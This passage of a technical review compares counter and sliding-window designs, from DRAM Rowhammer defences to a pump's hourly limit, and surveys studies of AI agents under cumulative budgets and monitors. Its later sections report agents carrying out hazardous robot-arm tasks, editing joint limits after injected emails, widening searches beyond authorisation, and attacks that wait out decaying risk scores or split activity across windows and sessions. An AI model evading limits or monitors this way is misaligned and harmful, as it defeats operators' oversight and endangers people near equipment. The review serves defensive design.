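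In FiRM-P, one version of their replacement, the two modes share a single allowance of 3,000 openings. The counters may let through 1,250 before a clearing and another 1,250 after it, which leaves 500 for sampling. To keep the risk equally low over so few openings, FiRM-P samples one opening in 25 around the switch instead of one in 150. Its counters take 352 bytes per bank. An actuator monitor with several modes likewise needs to start each new mode with the total that the previous one had already allowed.

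### When clearing counters helps the defender

An alarm pauses a whole memory channel for at least 350 nanoseconds, long enough for other programs to detect. In *When Mitigations Backfire*, Woo, Qu and colleagues (2025) showed in simulation that an attacker could use these pauses to learn how often another program had opened a row. They recovered half the bits of a 128-bit encryption key this way. Their design, TPRAC, avoids alarms by refreshing the neighbours of the busiest row at fixed intervals, regardless of what the programs are doing.

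When protective refreshes come at fixed intervals, an attacker does best by raising the counts of many rows together, so that the chip can't deal with them all in time. Clearing the counters every 32 milliseconds limits how many rows the attacker can prepare. With one protective refresh every 3.9 microseconds, a row can receive at most 572 openings if the chip clears the counters and 736 if it doesn't. With one every 15.6 microseconds, the figures are 2,138 and 3,220. This benefit depends on clearing the counters safely, as MOAT does, because careless clearing would bring back the doubling.

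Because clearing lowers the worst case, TPRAC can refresh less often for the same protection. The effect on speed is less than 1% for memory that can withstand at least 1,024 openings. At a limit of 128, programs run at 77.4% of baseline speed with regular clearing and 73.9% without it.

### Counting at the row that suffers the damage

*PVAC* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) counts openings at the rows that could be damaged, whereas MOAT and the other designs above count them at the row that causes the damage. When a program opens row 20, PVAC adds one to the counters of rows 18, 19, 21 and 22. It also resets row 20's own counter to zero, because opening a row restores its charge. Refreshing a row also restores its charge and resets its counter. Each counter therefore resets only when the hazard it measures is gone, so an attacker gains nothing by acting just before and just after a reset.

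PVAC also needs a smaller safety margin. If four rows can disturb the same neighbour, a design that counts at the source must limit each of them to about a quarter of what the neighbour can withstand, in case all four are heavily used. Kim and colleagues calculated how high the count could go before an alarm if no row may be disturbed more than 128 times. PVAC can wait for a count of 85 to 108, depending on how many protective refreshes follow each alarm, while the standard's counters must trigger an alarm at 3 to 19. Similarly, if four pumps feed a tank that can hold 100 litres, separate limits must restrict each pump to 25 litres, while a single limit on the tank's total lets any one pump deliver all 100.

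Counting at the source can cause alarms in idle memory. Each refresh opens a row, which adds to that row's counter. The basic scheme in the standard clears the counter only when the chip responds to high counts. In a model by Kim and colleagues with an alarm threshold of 64, an unused memory's counters reach the threshold after about two seconds. The protective refreshes then raise other counters and set off more alarms, which cuts the available bandwidth from 92% to 21%. *JENGA* (2026) also notes that protective refreshes can trigger further ones, a particular problem for systems that must respond within a fixed time.

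PVAC has to update five counters at every opening. It keeps them in a separate block that works in parallel with the main memory and takes up about 0.3% of its capacity. In simulations PVAC was among the fastest designs and MOAT was generally the slowest, partly because MOAT needs longer refreshes to clear its counters.

### A refresh works at once, but a motor cools slowly

A refresh removes the accumulated disturbance completely in less than a microsecond, so a memory counter can safely drop from its maximum to zero in one step. But a hot motor or a full tank recovers slowly. If a relay cleared its heat estimate as soon as a cooling fan started, the estimate would leave out the heat still in the windings.

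The quick refresh also lets most memory defences keep serving a program that has reached the limit. A pump's monitor has no equivalent to that refresh, so it must delay or refuse the next command. This makes BlockHammer, which slows the attacker down, the closest model for an actuator.

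## How little memory does a limit need to resist splitting?

An exact sliding window holds the pump to 100 litres in any 60 minutes, but the monitor has to store the time of each charge. The window rules that use less memory discard these times and let through up to twice the limit. A monitor can also keep a rough record of the times and count any charge that might still be in the window as if it were. It then never lets through more than the limit, but an agent with a legitimate need may have to wait longer or make do with less.

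The pump always runs at 50 litres a minute, so its monitor can count seconds of pumping instead of litres. The limit becomes 120 seconds of pumping in any 3,600.

### What an exact record costs

If every run lasts a whole number of seconds, the monitor can store one bit for each second of the past hour, set to 1 if the pump was running. That takes 3,600 bits, or 450 bytes. *Efficient Summing over Sliding Windows* (Ben Basat, Einziger and colleagues, 2016) proves that an exact counter needs at least that many bits if any pattern of ones and zeros may occur.

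Their proof supposes that two different histories leave the memory in the same state. The pump then stands idle until the window has dropped every second before the most recent one at which the histories differ. One history now has exactly one more second of pumping in the window than the other, because they agree on everything later. The memory is still in the same state for both, so the monitor reports the same total and is wrong about one of them. An exact counter therefore needs a separate state for each of the $2^{3600}$ possible histories, which takes 3,600 bits.

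The argument also applies to a monitor that only allows or refuses requests. When the totals differ by one, an agent can request a run that just fits within the limit under one history and exceeds it under the other.

The pump's limit of 120 ones per hour rules out most patterns. About $2^{754}$ histories remain, so 95 bytes would suffice in principle, although the encoding would be awkward to program. A plain list of 120 start times, at 12 bits each, takes 180 bytes.

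An exact limit is therefore practical for one pump with one-second commands, but it needs more memory as the commands get shorter or the window gets longer. If the pump accepts runs of a millisecond, the bitmap grows to 450 kilobytes and the list to 120,000 entries, both too large for a small controller.

### Merging old charges

*Maintaining Stream Statistics over Sliding Windows* (Datar, Gionis and colleagues, 2002) introduced the exponential histogram, which counts the events in a sliding window to within a chosen relative error ε. It records the newest events precisely and groups older ones together.

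Each bucket in the histogram stores the number of events it covers, always a power of two, and the time of the latest one. A new event gets its own bucket. When there are too many buckets of one size, the monitor merges the two oldest of that size into a bucket twice as large and keeps the later of their two times. This may leave too many buckets of the next size, which the monitor then merges in the same way.

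Suppose the histogram can keep at most two buckets of each size, and the pump runs for one second at 10:00, 10:10, 10:20, 10:30, 10:40, 10:50 and 10:55. The third run makes three buckets of size 1, so the monitor merges the two oldest. The seventh run causes two merges, which leave three buckets: one of size 4 dated 10:30, one of size 2 dated 10:50 and one of size 1 dated 10:55.

At 11:15 the runs at 10:00 and 10:10 are more than an hour old, so the true count is five. The monitor can't exclude them because it stores only one time for the bucket of four, 10:30, and keeps the whole bucket until 11:30. Every newer bucket lies entirely within the window, so only the oldest one can cause an error. Datar and colleagues count half of the oldest bucket, which here gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.

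To keep the relative error below ε, they set k = 1/ε and keep k/2 or k/2 + 1 buckets of every size except the largest, which may have fewer. If S is the true count, the oldest bucket then contains at most 2εS events, so counting half of it is wrong by at most εS.

That estimate can be too low, which is no good for a strict limit. With an error of 5%, an agent could pump about 105 litres before the estimate reached 100. The remedy is to count the oldest bucket in full. The resulting total, U, satisfies

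$$S \le U \le (1 + 2\varepsilon)\,S.$$

If the monitor allows a command only when U plus the new charge is at most L, the true total can't exceed L. The right-hand side limits how much legitimate use the monitor blocks. At ε = 5%, U is at most 10% too high, so the monitor never blocks a command that would leave the true total at or below about 91 litres.

A designer who borrows a published method has to check whether its errors make the total too high or too low. Datar and colleagues describe saving more memory by rounding each bucket's age up to a power of two. This makes charges look older than they are, so some may drop out after only half the window. An actuator's monitor would have to round ages down. The smooth histogram, which Suzuki and Yamaguchi (2026) describe in *Approximate Maintenance of Maximum Subarray Sum in the Sliding Window Model*, keeps several running totals that began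 at different times. The two oldest began on either side of the window's start. The standard method reports the younger one, which is never too high, but a limit has to use the older one because it covers the whole window.

The histogram needs on the order of (1/ε)·log²N bits of memory for a window of N time steps, because the number of buckets and the length of each stored time both grow with the logarithm of N. Datar and colleagues prove that no method with the same relative error, even a randomized one, can reduce this by more than a constant factor.

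For the pump's 120 one-second runs, the histogram saves a modest amount of memory. At ε = 5%, their formula gives at most 51 buckets, or about 96 bytes. With runs measured in milliseconds, it gives at most 160 buckets, or about 520 bytes instead of the bitmap's 450 kilobytes. One histogram can also serve several limits, such as an hourly and a ten-minute one, because it can estimate the count for any window up to the longest.

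A single command can trigger a merge at every bucket size, or about 14 merges in the millisecond version. Memory can also go unused, as Sun and Li (2019) point out in *Flattened Exponential Histogram for Sliding Window Queries over Data Streams*, because hardware usually reserves it in advance and many buckets stay empty when activity is low. Their version uses the spare buckets to delay merging, which made it seven times more accurate on average in their tests with the same memory. A limit built on it would refuse fewer legitimate commands, but the worst-case error is unchanged.

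### A fixed error in one bit per block

Ben Basat and colleagues (2016) limit the absolute error instead of the relative one. To keep the error to at most 5 seconds, the pump's monitor would divide the hour into 360 blocks of 10 seconds and keep one bit for each.

A running count rises with every second of pumping. At the end of a block, if the count has reached 10, the monitor sets that block's bit to 1 and subtracts 10 from the count. Otherwise it sets the bit to 0. The count then carries over to the next block, which prevents errors from accumulating. To estimate the past hour's use, the monitor multiplies the number of set bits by 10 and adds the running count. It then makes two small corrections, one for the part of the oldest block that has left the window and one to centre the error.

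In general, the method needs about 1/(2ε) + 2·log₂W bits, where ε is now the error as a fraction of the whole window. For the pump, that is 387 bits, or 49 bytes. The estimate can be up to 5 seconds too low, so a strict monitor adds 5 seconds before comparing it with the limit. The sum can then be up to 10 seconds too high, so the monitor may start refusing at 110 seconds of pumping, or about 92 litres.

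The method works best when the limit is a large fraction of what the actuator could do at full power. In one of the paper's examples, the method needs about 100 bytes for an hourly average of a gold price sampled every millisecond, while an exponential histogram needs 41 kilobytes. The pump's limit is only a thirtieth of its full hourly output, so the method needs many small blocks to give a useful estimate.

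### One counter more than the window needs

A simpler design needs no estimate at all. Divide time into blocks of length W/k, and keep one counter for the current block and one for each of the k blocks before it. Allow a command with charge c only if

$$C_0 + C_1 + \dots + C_k + c \le L,$$

where $C_0$ is the current block's counter and $C_k$ is the oldest. When a new block begins, discard the oldest counter and start a new one at zero.

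This holds because any interval of length W contains at most k block boundaries, so it touches at most k + 1 blocks. When the monitor checked the last charge in the interval, it summed the charges in that charge's block and the k blocks before it, which together contain every charge in the interval. That sum was at most L, so the charges in the interval total at most L.

For the pump, k = 6 gives ten-minute blocks and seven counters. If the agent pumps 100 litres from 10:58 to 11:00, the charge is recorded in the block that began at 10:50 and counts until 12:00, so every litre counts for at least an hour. If the agent pumps from 10:50 to 10:52 instead, the charge also counts until 12:00, eight to ten minutes longer than under an exact window. The agent can shorten its wait by pumping at the end of a block, but never below the wait that an exact window would impose.

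The cost is a lower average. Any k + 1 consecutive blocks contain at most L and together last (k + 1)W/k, so the highest rate an agent can sustain is

$$\frac{L}{(k+1)W/k} = \frac{k}{k+1}\cdot\frac{L}{W}.$$

This is 50% of the ideal rate for k = 1, 86% for k = 6 and 98% for k = 60. For the pump, these rates are 50, 86 and 98 litres an hour. In every case, the limit allows a burst of 100 litres once the pump has been idle long enough.

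With k = 1, the monitor adds the previous hour's full total to the current hour's. The two-counter approximation used by web services does the same but gradually reduces the weight of the previous hour, which lets an agent pump 197 litres in 60 minutes. Keeping the full weight prevents this without using more memory. The average drops to 50 litres an hour, the same as under a fixed window with half the limit, but the agent can still pump 100 litres at once.

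Datar and colleagues rejected equal blocks because most of the activity might fall in the one block that has partly expired, which would make the estimate badly wrong. When the blocks enforce a limit instead of measuring activity, the only effect is that some charges count for up to W/k too long.

Ben Basat, Einziger and Friedman (2017) studied the same arrangement for network traffic in *Give Me Some Slack*. The sum must be exact, but the length of the window it covers may vary between W and W(1 + τ), where τ corresponds to 1/k. Their algorithm keeps a ring of block totals, a running total of all the blocks, and a counter for the block in progress. To monitor a 100-gigabit link over 24 hours with ten minutes of slack, it needs 800 bytes, while an earlier approximate method over an exact window needs about 120 kilobytes. They prove that any deterministic algorithm for the problem needs at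 least about a quarter as much memory as theirs.

When a pump run crosses a block boundary, the monitor should count all its litres in the later block. If a run from 10:59 to 11:01 were counted in the block that ends at 11:00, the litres pumped after 11:00 would drop out of the sum up to a minute early.

### Compared with a leaky bucket

A leaky bucket with capacity b and drain rate r also keeps every window of length W within the limit L, provided b + rW is no greater than L. It stores only one number and one timestamp, but allowing a larger burst lowers the average rate it can permit. To match the seven-counter design's 86 litres an hour, the bucket's capacity can be only 14 litres, or about 17 seconds of pumping. If it allowed the full 100-litre burst, its drain rate would have to be zero.

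The bucket does return its allowance more smoothly than two hourly counters. If an agent pumps 50 litres at once under a 50-litre bucket that drains 50 litres an hour, it can pump another 25 litres half an hour later. With the counters, an agent that pumps 100 litres at the start of an hour can pump no more for nearly two hours. A bucket suits a pump that tops up a tank in small, regular amounts, and the counters suit one that must occasionally deliver a large amount quickly.

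### Commands too small to count

All of these guarantees assume that the monitor never records less than the actuator delivers. Rounding can break that assumption. If the monitor rounds each run to the nearest second, a run of 0.4 seconds registers as zero. An agent that starts such a run every half second can pump 2,400 litres an hour while the recorded total stays at zero.

The monitor should always round up the time it counts for each run. A 0.4-second run then counts as a full second, so an agent that uses only such runs gets 40 of its 100 litres. If legitimate work needs short runs, the monitor can count in milliseconds, which takes 17 bits per counter instead of 7 and adds about 9 bytes to the seven-counter design. It still has to round up anything shorter than a millisecond.

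Rounding up also sets a minimum charge, $c_{\min}$, which limits a list of past commands to $L/c_{\min}$ entries.

The algorithms with a fixed absolute error in the 2016 and 2017 papers round each arrival to the nearest value they can store. Their error bounds hold because only one item arrives per time step, so a window of W steps contains at most W small rounding errors. A pump monitor that accepts any number of commands per second has no such bound, so the designer would need to change the rounding.

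A leaky bucket has to round its drain down as well. The 50-litre bucket drains one second's worth of pumping per minute. If the monitor rounds each partial minute up, every request drains a full second, even if the monitor refuses it, so an agent could empty a full bucket with 60 refused requests. If the monitor rounds down but saves the current time at each request, it discards the partial minute, and frequent requests stop the bucket from draining. The monitor can avoid both problems by storing the total as draining time, with 60 seconds for each second pumped, so that it only has to subtract elapsed seconds.

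### Why random summaries are a poor fit

Many programs that process large data streams save memory by making random choices, such as keeping a random sample. Their usual guarantees assume the input doesn't depend on those choices. An agent that adjusts its commands after each response breaks this assumption.

A monitor might pick six seconds of the minute at random when it is installed, check the pump only during those same six seconds of every minute, and multiply the result by ten. The estimate would be about right for ordinary use. But an agent can find out which seconds count by testing each one and noting how much sooner the refusals begin. It can then pump 2,700 litres an hour by using only the other 54 seconds of each minute, and the recorded total will be zero.

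*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes similar attacks on standard methods. In one, an adversary submits numbers to a program that keeps a random sample, and can see which ones it keeps. The adversary starts with the range from 0 to 1 and always submits the midpoint of its current range. If the program keeps the number, the adversary moves to the upper half of the range. If not, it moves to the lower half. At the end, the sample consists of exactly the smallest numbers submitted, so its median is far from the median of all the numbers submitted.

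Another attack targets a method that gives every item a random plus or minus sign and estimates the size of the data from the signed sum. The adversary adds items one at a time and keeps only those that raise the estimate noticeably. These items fit the hidden signs, so the estimate ends up far too high. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method fails even if the adversary can only add items.

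Ben-Eliezer and colleagues note that deterministic methods are correct on every possible input, including one that an adversary builds step by step. This makes them immune, even if the agent can read the monitor's memory. The proof for the k + 1 counters assumes nothing about what the agent knows, so no part of the design has to be secret.

Randomised methods can sometimes withstand an adversary. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a somewhat larger random sample can withstand adaptive inputs for many purposes. *The White-Box Adversarial Data Stream Model* (Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues, 2022) goes further by letting the adversary see the program's memory and all its past random choices. It still gives a randomised method that identifies the most frequent items in a stream with a probability of at least three quarters. That may be enough for traffic statistics, but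 a monitor that failed one time in four would be too unreliable to guard against a flood.

Randomisation also saves little memory. *Randomized Sliding Window Algorithms for Regular Languages* (Ganardi, Hucke and Lohrey, 2018) proves that if a randomised sliding-window program, with high probability, gives no wrong answer at any point in a stream, a deterministic program can do the same job in the same space. *Sketch-based Querying of Distributed Sliding-Window Data Streams* (Papapetrou, Garofalakis and Deligiannakis, 2012) reports that summaries built on exponential histograms, which are deterministic, needed at most a tenth of the memory and computation of those built on randomised window counters, with very little loss of accuracy.

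Papapetrou and colleagues use random hashing to let many items share a few counters, much as BlockHammer does for memory rows. Sharing can only raise a count, so it would be safe for a plant with thousands of valves, provided that any other error in a shared counter is also an overcount. The risk is that an agent that learns which valves share counters could use up another valve's allowance, leaving that valve unavailable.

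### A monitor in eleven bytes

The seven-counter design is small enough for almost any controller. Each counter holds at most 120 seconds, which fits in one byte. The monitor also needs one byte for the running total, one to mark the current block and two to time it, which brings the total to 11 bytes. With k = 60, the same layout takes 65 bytes. A second copy in non-volatile memory would preserve the record through a power cut.

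For each command, the monitor subtracts the total from L, compares the result with the charge, and adds the charge to the current counter and to the total. At each block boundary, it moves the marker forward, subtracts the oldest counter from the total and sets that counter to zero. These steps need no multiplication or division, and their number doesn't grow with k. If the monitor has slept through several boundaries, it repeats the boundary step for each one, up to k + 1 times. If it has lost its record, it can write L into the current counter, which blocks the pump for 60 to 70 minutes.

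The table compares the designs for the pump, assuming each run lasts a whole number of seconds. Memory figures exclude the program itself, and the last two columns show how much each design hinders legitimate use. The first two rows are the rules that let the pump exceed the limit.

| Design | Memory (bytes) | Most in any 60 minutes (litres) | Burst after a long idle period (litres) | Sustained rate (litres an hour) |
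|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, full limit | 3 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Two counters, previous hour's weight reduced | 4 | 197 | 100 | 100 |
| Fixed window, half the limit | 3 | 100 | 50, or 100 across a boundary | 50 |
| Leaky bucket, b = 50, r = 50 an hour | 4 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Leaky bucket, b = 20, r = 80 an hour | 4 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Two counters, full weight (k = 1) | 4 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
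| Seven counters (k = 6) | 11 | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| 61 counters (k = 60) | 65 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| One bit per block, 5 seconds added | 49 | 100 | at least 91 | at least 91 |
| Exponential histogram, upper total, ε = 5% | up to 96 | 100 | 100 | at least 91 |
| List of up to 120 times | 180 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One bit per second | 450 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

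## Do AI agents split hazardous activity, and do the budgets built for them hold?

An AI agent that can write and run programs can split activity across periods with a short program that uses a timer. It is less clear whether an agent's training or planning would lead it to do so, or whether a deployed model has already done it with physical equipment. None of the studies discussed below documents such a case, but none was designed to find one, so this is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

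### A robot arm and an air-handling plant

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, tested coding agents that control a robot arm. The agent receives camera images, can use files and a command line, and writes a program at each step to move the arm. Three OpenAI models (GPT-6-Astra, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6.1-Terra) attempted 36 hazardous tasks in simulation, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth. No model refused a task or asked for confirmation, and between 72% and 94% of attempts ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. On a real arm, GPT-6-Astra was given five tasks, once each, and carried out all of them. None of the tasks involved a cumulative limit, so the tests don't show whether an agent like this would pump 100 litres, wait an hour and pump again, although it could.

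Some of the tasks suggest that editing a limit is easier than splitting activity to stay under it. In one, an email falsely states that a joint can rotate only 40 degrees, and the agent changes the limit in the arm's configuration file from 320 degrees to 40, which stays in force in later sessions. Attacks of this kind, through emails, driver output or forged vendor updates, succeeded 82% to 91% of the time. This one made the arm less useful, but an agent with the same access could raise a limit. If the agent can edit the file that holds the pump's limit L, the choice of window hardly matters.

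The air-handling plant described at the start comes closest to a direct observation of whether agents split hazardous activity, because language models controlled real equipment there under a cumulative limit. The agents hit that limit nine times, whereas an agent splitting its activity skilfully would have stayed just inside it.

### What optimisation rewards

An agent trained to pump as much water as possible under a fixed limit of 100 litres per clock hour will use all 100 litres every hour, but it gains nothing by saving them for the end of the hour. If it pumps as soon as each hour begins, it delivers 100 litres from 10:00 and another 100 from 11:00, and no 60-minute period contains more than 100 litres.

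The four-minute burst across the hour helps the agent only if the goal rewards having a lot of water at once. If the task is to have 150 litres in the tank at 11:02, the outlet drains too fast for evenly spaced deliveries to reach that level, so the agent can succeed only by pumping on both sides of the boundary. A planner that knows the rule and the time would find that solution without being told to evade the limit.

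The same reasoning applies to policies trained under a cost budget that resets with each episode. Such a policy is not penalized for using its full budget in every episode, even if heat or water in the physical system carries over into the next. This prediction follows from the training objective and still needs to be tested in an experiment where the hazard persists after the episode ends.

An early example of a trained agent with a renewing allowance is the radio jammer in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which learned by trial and error to disrupt another user. In each time slot, the user picked one of 16 channels, two of which worked, and the jammer tried to pick the same one. To save power, the researchers limited the jammer to transmitting in a set fraction of the slots in each period, and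 it transmitted only when its confidence in its guess was high enough. In periods when its confidence rose, it used up its allowance early and stayed silent until the next period.

The apparent splitting came from a stopping rule that the researchers wrote by hand. The jammer's neural network couldn't have learned to exploit the boundary because it received its recent observations of the channels, but not the remaining allowance or the time left in the period. The study is better evidence that capping an agent's activity doesn't cap the harm in proportion if the agent can choose the most damaging moments to act. Allowed to jam 30% of the slots in each period of 1,000, the jammer cut the user's success rate to 34.6%, compared with more than 85% without jamming.

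An agent that meets a limit may also look for a way round it instead of waiting. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) ran agents in two scenarios without an attacker, where a web server returned an error. The undefended agent did something unsafe in 11% of runs when the server rejected requests because of a rate limit, and in 83% when the requested page didn't exist. Typical unsafe responses were trying addresses the user hadn't asked for and widening the search beyond what the user had authorised. The equivalent at the pump would be opening a second valve because the first had used up its allowance.

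### Waiting out a risk score

Wu and colleagues, whose analysis of fading risk scores appeared earlier, also tested the idea on AI agents. Their system, LoopHarness, supervises an agent that works through many tasks unattended. Every comparable defence they knew of resets its safety record with each task, although the agent's memory and the attacker's progress carry over.

The researchers built 200 episodes of ten tasks each, using software tools simulated by an existing benchmark. In each attack episode, LoopHarness recorded evidence of an attack with a risk of 0.8. After one, two or four quiet steps, the agent attempted an action that LoopHarness blocks while the risk score is 0.5 or higher. Each episode had a clean twin with the same target task but no attack. They compared a score that resets at every step, one that keeps 70% of its value at each step, and one that latches.

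| Rule for the risk score | Attack success after 1 quiet step | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 97.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Decay | 0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Latch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under decay, the gate opened after two quiet steps, as the waiting-time formula predicts. Wherever the gate was open, attacks succeeded as often as the agent completed the clean twins. The gate therefore stopped no attacks there, and the few that failed were probably tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

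The experimenters scheduled the quiet steps themselves, so the test measures what an attacker gains by being patient, not whether a model would choose to be patient. They used no physical equipment and ran the test with one set of models and one random seed.

A remembered score helps only if something acts on it. When Wu and colleagues removed the component that enforces the limits, attack success in this test returned to 97%, even though the score still latched. They had not expected this result.

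Another of their tests is closer to testing a cumulative limit. It resubmitted a job that the agent had already completed and that the rules allowed to run only once. The full system let the job run again in one episode out of 200, compared with 97% of episodes without the enforcing component. Across all five kinds of attack in this group of tests, the success rate fell from 97.6% with no defence to 0.1%.

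Repetition alone was less effective than a simple calculation suggests. If a guard stops 95% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through exceeds 50% after 14 attempts. But in a separate test of the ordinary per-task guard, the share of episodes with a successful attack rose from 2.9% over five tasks to 6.2% over ten and stayed there over 20. A guard that follows fixed rules blocks the same trick every time, so an attacker has to change something between attempts, and splitting the activity changes its timing.

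### A bound on unauthorised actions

LoopHarness also comes with a proof. Let B be the number of suspicious irreversible actions after which the system halts, and let m be the most irreversible actions it can carry out in one iteration. Some unauthorised actions satisfy every written rule, so only a separate checker can catch them. Let δ be the smallest chance that this checker flags an iteration containing such an action. The expected number of unauthorised actions in an episode is then at most

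$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta},$$

however long the episode lasts. With B = 5, m = 2 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 6 + 4 = 10.

The first part covers actions that break a written rule. At the last check before the system halts, the count is at most B − 1, and at most m more actions can follow before the next check. The second part covers actions that satisfy the rules. Each iteration with such an action has at least a δ probability of ending the episode, so on average at most 1/δ such iterations occur, each with up to m actions.

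The proof rests on three assumptions:

- every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and the number per iteration is limited;
- the checker's chance of detection never falls below δ, whatever the attacker has done before, and any detection halts the system;
- nothing lowers the count during an episode, including a restart or a restored backup.

The first and third are engineering matters and match what a pump monitor needs. The second is an empirical claim about a language model. Wu and colleagues attacked the system in 18 ways. It stopped about 51% of attempts that used the most effective attack, and 39% when the checker used the same model as the agent. They point out that these figures don't measure δ directly.

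Only the second part of the bound matters for strategic splitting. LoopHarness leaves approved actions out of B because otherwise a long series of legitimate requests would look like a runaway agent. But splitting uses only permitted commands, so a pump under this system could deliver its 100 litres every hour without adding to the count, and only the checker might stop it. A limit on litres has to count every litre, whether or not the command looks suspicious. The bound also covers only one episode, and the algorithm resets its counts to zero at the start of the next.

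The latch does not strengthen this bound, and it has the drawback described earlier. In a test where the attacker's only aim was to trigger the latch, nobody could clear it, so no episode completed all its work. In clean episodes of the same length, the system completed everything.

A second proof explains why a more capable monitor can't always replace a better record. If a monitor's observations during an attack are statistically identical to those during innocent work, it must raise alarms equally often in both cases. To catch 95% of attacks, it would also have to stop at least 95% of innocent episodes. Suppose two pumps feed the same tank and each has its own monitor. The first monitor receives the same commands whether the second pump is idle or running at its full allowance, so it can't distinguish the two cases from those commands. A running total shared across both pumps would show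 the difference.

### One budget for a whole fleet

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes a shared budget for AI agents that spend money, delete data or take other steps that are hard to undo. In its example, a company has 50 purchasing agents that may each place orders of up to $50,000, and it can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. When a price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order is within its own limit. In 300 simulated runs with only these individual limits, losses averaged 2.4 times what the company could tolerate. With 1,000 agents, they reached 48 times that amount.

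Before each order goes through, the shared budget charges it 52% of its value, a cautious estimate of what the company could not recover. With this budget, losses stayed within the tolerance in every run. An attacker who split a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got all of it past the individual limits but only $459,000 past the shared budget, however small the pieces. With a delay of 50 time steps, a circuit breaker that stopped the fleet after observing losses let them reach 2.2 times the tolerance, because the orders had already gone through.

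The budget renews at the end of each window, so an attacker can get more through by spreading a campaign over several windows. When an attacker used three windows, the renewals let through 72% of the campaign. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend short windows against bursts and long ones against campaigns, but a single fixed budget for the whole campaign either blocked ordinary work or made no difference.

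This budget handles exceptions better than many motor relays. An approved exception draws on a separate, audited allowance and leaves the ordinary budget and its history intact, whereas an emergency override on a relay can erase the record. Allowing up to 50 approved exceptions per window restored 93% of ordinary activity after a burst and added $75,000 of recorded exposure.

The guarantee depends on charging the budget correctly. When the software charged half the correct amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, that rose to 77%. Litres pumped are easier to measure than future losses. But if a worn valve delivers twice the recorded flow, the pump can still deliver twice the limit, even if the running total is added up correctly.

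Agents can create a hazard together without coordinating. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded runs from two public benchmarks, including some where many agents with different tasks read the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents exposed to an instruction carried out the same external action. If each of those agents controlled its own pump, separate hourly limits on the pumps would do little to protect a shared drain.

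### A threshold that rises when the agent insists

RATION, the system by Du and colleagues, tracks totals within a single task. In their example, a planted log entry makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

The system has two kinds of cumulative limit. If the user's request states a total, such as at most three emails, the monitor blocks any call that would exceed it. Other thresholds come from records of similar tasks and cover the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact someone outside, and the amount of text processed. By default, each is set at a level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed within.

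When an agent reaches one of these learned thresholds, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It also raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. If the agent still thinks the action is necessary, it may propose it again. After five interventions the threshold has grown by a factor of

$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6.$$

A learned threshold of 100 litres would become about 759 litres. After nine interventions it would be about 3,844 litres, more than the pump can deliver in an hour at full power. The paper describes no ceiling on this growth. The rule suits a task that runs longer than usual, but it can't protect a tank, so a designer would need a fixed limit for any physical hazard.

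Even the fixed limits reset with each task. If two requests each allow 100 litres, the agent can pump 200 litres in total. To prevent this, the monitor needs to keep a running total for the pump across tasks.

Cumulative limits helped against prompt injection. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time without a defence and 22.4% with limits on single actions taken from the user's request. Adding limits on totals, also taken from the request, lowered this to 9.1%. A list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%, and the learned thresholds to 1.4%. On part of another benchmark, the learned thresholds did not change the attack success rate. These attacks added unwanted work to one task, so they don't test the limits against an attacker who spreads the work over several tasks.

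One attack targeted the rising threshold. Its planted text instructed the agent to repeat the identical call if asked at a checkpoint whether the action was necessary. The attack succeeded in 0.6% of cases with the defence, but in only 9% without any defence. Most of the agents never accepted the instruction, so the result is weak evidence of what a fully persuaded agent could do.

### A budget that only falls

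Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives an agent a risk budget. Before each action, the software makes a cautious estimate of how much more risk the action carries than a safe alternative, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email. It allows the action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts the estimate from that budget. As long as the estimates are high enough, the total extra risk from the agent's actions can't exceed the initial budget.

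The pricing rule also removes the benefit of splitting an action. If E is the exposure so far and an action adds ΔE, the charge is

$$\Phi(E + \Delta E) - \Phi(E),$$

where Φ gives the total charge for any level of exposure. Suppose Φ(E) = E²/100 for litres pumped. A single run of 100 litres costs 100. Two runs of 50 litres cost 25 and then 75, which is the same total.

This holds only if both runs count towards the same E. If the agent makes the second run in a new session where E starts at zero, each run costs 25, and the total of 50 is half the proper price. Chen says the result doesn't prevent splitting across sessions, legal entities or stand-in agents, and recommends combining the records of everything under common control.

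Because the budget never refills, an agent gains nothing by waiting. But a pump with such a budget eventually stops, just as it would under a lifetime cap. Someone then has to top up the budget, and the proof doesn't cover how often they may do so. The estimates are another weak point because, as Chen acknowledges, an agent that chooses its actions in response to them can invalidate the statistics behind the usual calibration methods. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

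### Keeping to the rules over a long session

If a language model could reliably keep track of a limit itself, a separate monitor would matter less. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested how well models follow safety rules while directing a humanoid robot, using 40 text-based sessions of 100 commands each. The rules appeared once, at the start, and included a speed cap when a person was within a metre and a stop when the camera was disconnected. Every rule depended only on current conditions, so no model had to keep a running total.

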